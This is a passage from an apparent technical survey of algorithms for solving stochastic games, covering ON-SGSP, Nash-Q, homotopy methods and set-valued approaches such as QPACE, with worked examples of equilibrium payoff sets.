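The sum is negative for defection whenever a player mixes the two actions, whatever the other player does. The printed rule therefore drives both players towards mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium. The proof wrongly assumes that an action that benefits the player who takes it also has a positive total advantage, so the convergence theorem does not hold as stated.

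The experiments could not reveal this problem. In the one-state game where Nash-Q usually failed, ON-SGSP reached the mixed equilibrium in 99 of 100 runs and the deterministic equilibrium in the remaining run. But eight of that game's nine cells have the same total payoff, so a player who deviates seldom gains less than the other player loses.

In the second test, two agents try to meet on a 30 × 30 grid with 810,000 joint states. ON-SGSP brought them into a 4 × 4 area after about 20 million iterations. Nash-Q reached only an 8 × 8 area after about 50 million and had not settled. Fifty million iterations took ON-SGSP about 42 minutes and Nash-Q nearly 50 hours, because Nash-Q solves a stage game at each iteration. Friend-Q took about 33 minutes, but it explored poorly and drove the agents into a corner. The test shows that ON-SGSP is fast, but it provides little evidence about games with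 conflicting interests because both agents receive the same reward.

Prasad and colleagues also describe a 2009 method by Natalia Akchurina, which numerically solves differential equations from evolutionary game theory, where actions that do better than average become more common. The evidence that it converges comes from experiments on randomly generated games.

### Following a path from an easier problem

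Homotopy methods, which economists use to solve models of dynamic competition, start with an easy problem and gradually change it into the game of interest. According to Prasad and colleagues, one such method starts from a separate Markov decision process for each player and follows a path of solutions to a stationary Nash equilibrium.

The keep-or-send game is small enough to trace such a path by hand. Suppose each player starts with a fixed guess that the other sends half the time. Each player's belief puts weight λ on the other's actual policy and 1 − λ on the guess, and λ rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the players ignore each other's actual policies, and at λ = 1 they play the real game. Player 1 prefers to send if it believes player 2 sends with probability below 5/12, while player 2 prefers to send if it believes player 1 sends with probability above 2/3.

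| λ | Probability that player 1 sends | Probability that player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| At 1/6 | Rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| From 1/6 to 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| At 1/3 | 1 | Rises from 0 to 1/4 |
| From 1/3 to 1 | Falls from 1 to 2/3 | Rises from 1/4 to 5/12 |

When player 1 becomes indifferent at λ = 1/6, the method holds λ fixed and moves the player through every mixture of keeping and sending, whereas value iteration would switch directly from one action to the other. The path ends at the game's only stationary equilibrium and gives its action probabilities, which the Q-values don't contain.

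The method needs a full model, and the computation per step grows exponentially with the number of players. A path can also be very long, and in some games λ has to fall for a while before it can rise again. Prasad and colleagues consider homotopy methods practical only for small problems.

### Keeping every achievable payoff

Set-valued methods work like the operator on payoff sets for repeated games, but store a separate set of equilibrium payoff vectors for each state. In 2007, Murray and Gordon gave an exact version for Markov games, but it may need infinitely many sweeps and increasingly complicated sets. In *Solving Stochastic Games*, Mac Dermed and Isbell turned it into an approximation with bounded error.

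Their example is the quit-or-send game with γ = 0.9. If A quits, A gets 1 and B gets −2; if B quits, A gets 2 and B gets −1. The achievable payoffs in A's state form a triangle with corners (1, −0.5), (1, −2) and (1.8, −0.9).

One backup leaves this triangle unchanged. By hand calculation, the achievable set in B's state is a triangle with corners (2, −1), (0.9, −0.45) and (0.9, −1). If A sends, these outcomes are discounted by 0.9, and the players can agree on any that still gives A at least the 1 it could get by quitting. This leaves the triangle with corners (1.8, −0.9), (1, −0.5) and (1, −0.9). Adding the outcome (1, −2), where A quits at once, and taking all weighted averages gives back the original triangle for A's state.

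In A's state, the stationary equilibrium gives A a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of about −1.11. The corner (1, −0.5) is better for B and no worse for A. To achieve it, A keeps sending and B sometimes quits, according to a shared random signal. B would rather ignore the signal, but A would then quit on its next turn, leaving B with a discounted loss of 1.8 instead of 1. The policy must therefore depend on whether a player has defected, so it is not stationary.

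The method starts from sets known to be too large, such as all payoffs within the game's limits. Shrinking the set of future payoffs never adds equilibrium outcomes, so each backup either shrinks the sets or leaves them unchanged. A tiny change can still remove a large part of a set, just as it can make a Nash value jump. But the sets cannot cycle, because a payoff vector never returns once a backup has removed it.

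Mac Dermed and Isbell's algorithm stops when no set shrinks by more than a chosen ε₁ in a sweep. No player can then gain more than ε₁/(1 − γ) by deviating, which is 0.1 if ε₁ is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The algorithm also replaces each set with a slightly larger one whose sides face in fixed directions. This limits the set's complexity without letting the set grow from one sweep to the next. The players still need a bargaining rule to select an outcome, but they apply it only once the sets are known, so it no longer affects the backups.

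An earlier algorithm becomes impractical beyond two players with three actions each. In *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues reduced the work to a series of linear programs, one for each side of each state's set of equilibrium payoffs. Their algorithm, QPACE, was about 240 times faster than the earlier one in tests with ten states, two players and two actions each. Its running time still grows exponentially with the number of players.

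For the Chicken matrix, the achievable set has corners at (7, 2), (2, 7), (5.25, 5.25) and (3.6, 3.6), so it contains every outcome that correlated-Q's selection rules could pick.

QPACE enforces agreements by threatening that if one player defects, all the others will try to keep its payoff as low as possible for the rest of the game. This limits the defector to its foe value, which MacDermed and colleagues computed with friend-or-foe Q-learning. Carrying out the threat may also hurt the players who punish, so they might not want to follow through. The method can be restricted to credible threats, but some of the payoffs that depended on harsher threats may then drop out of the set.
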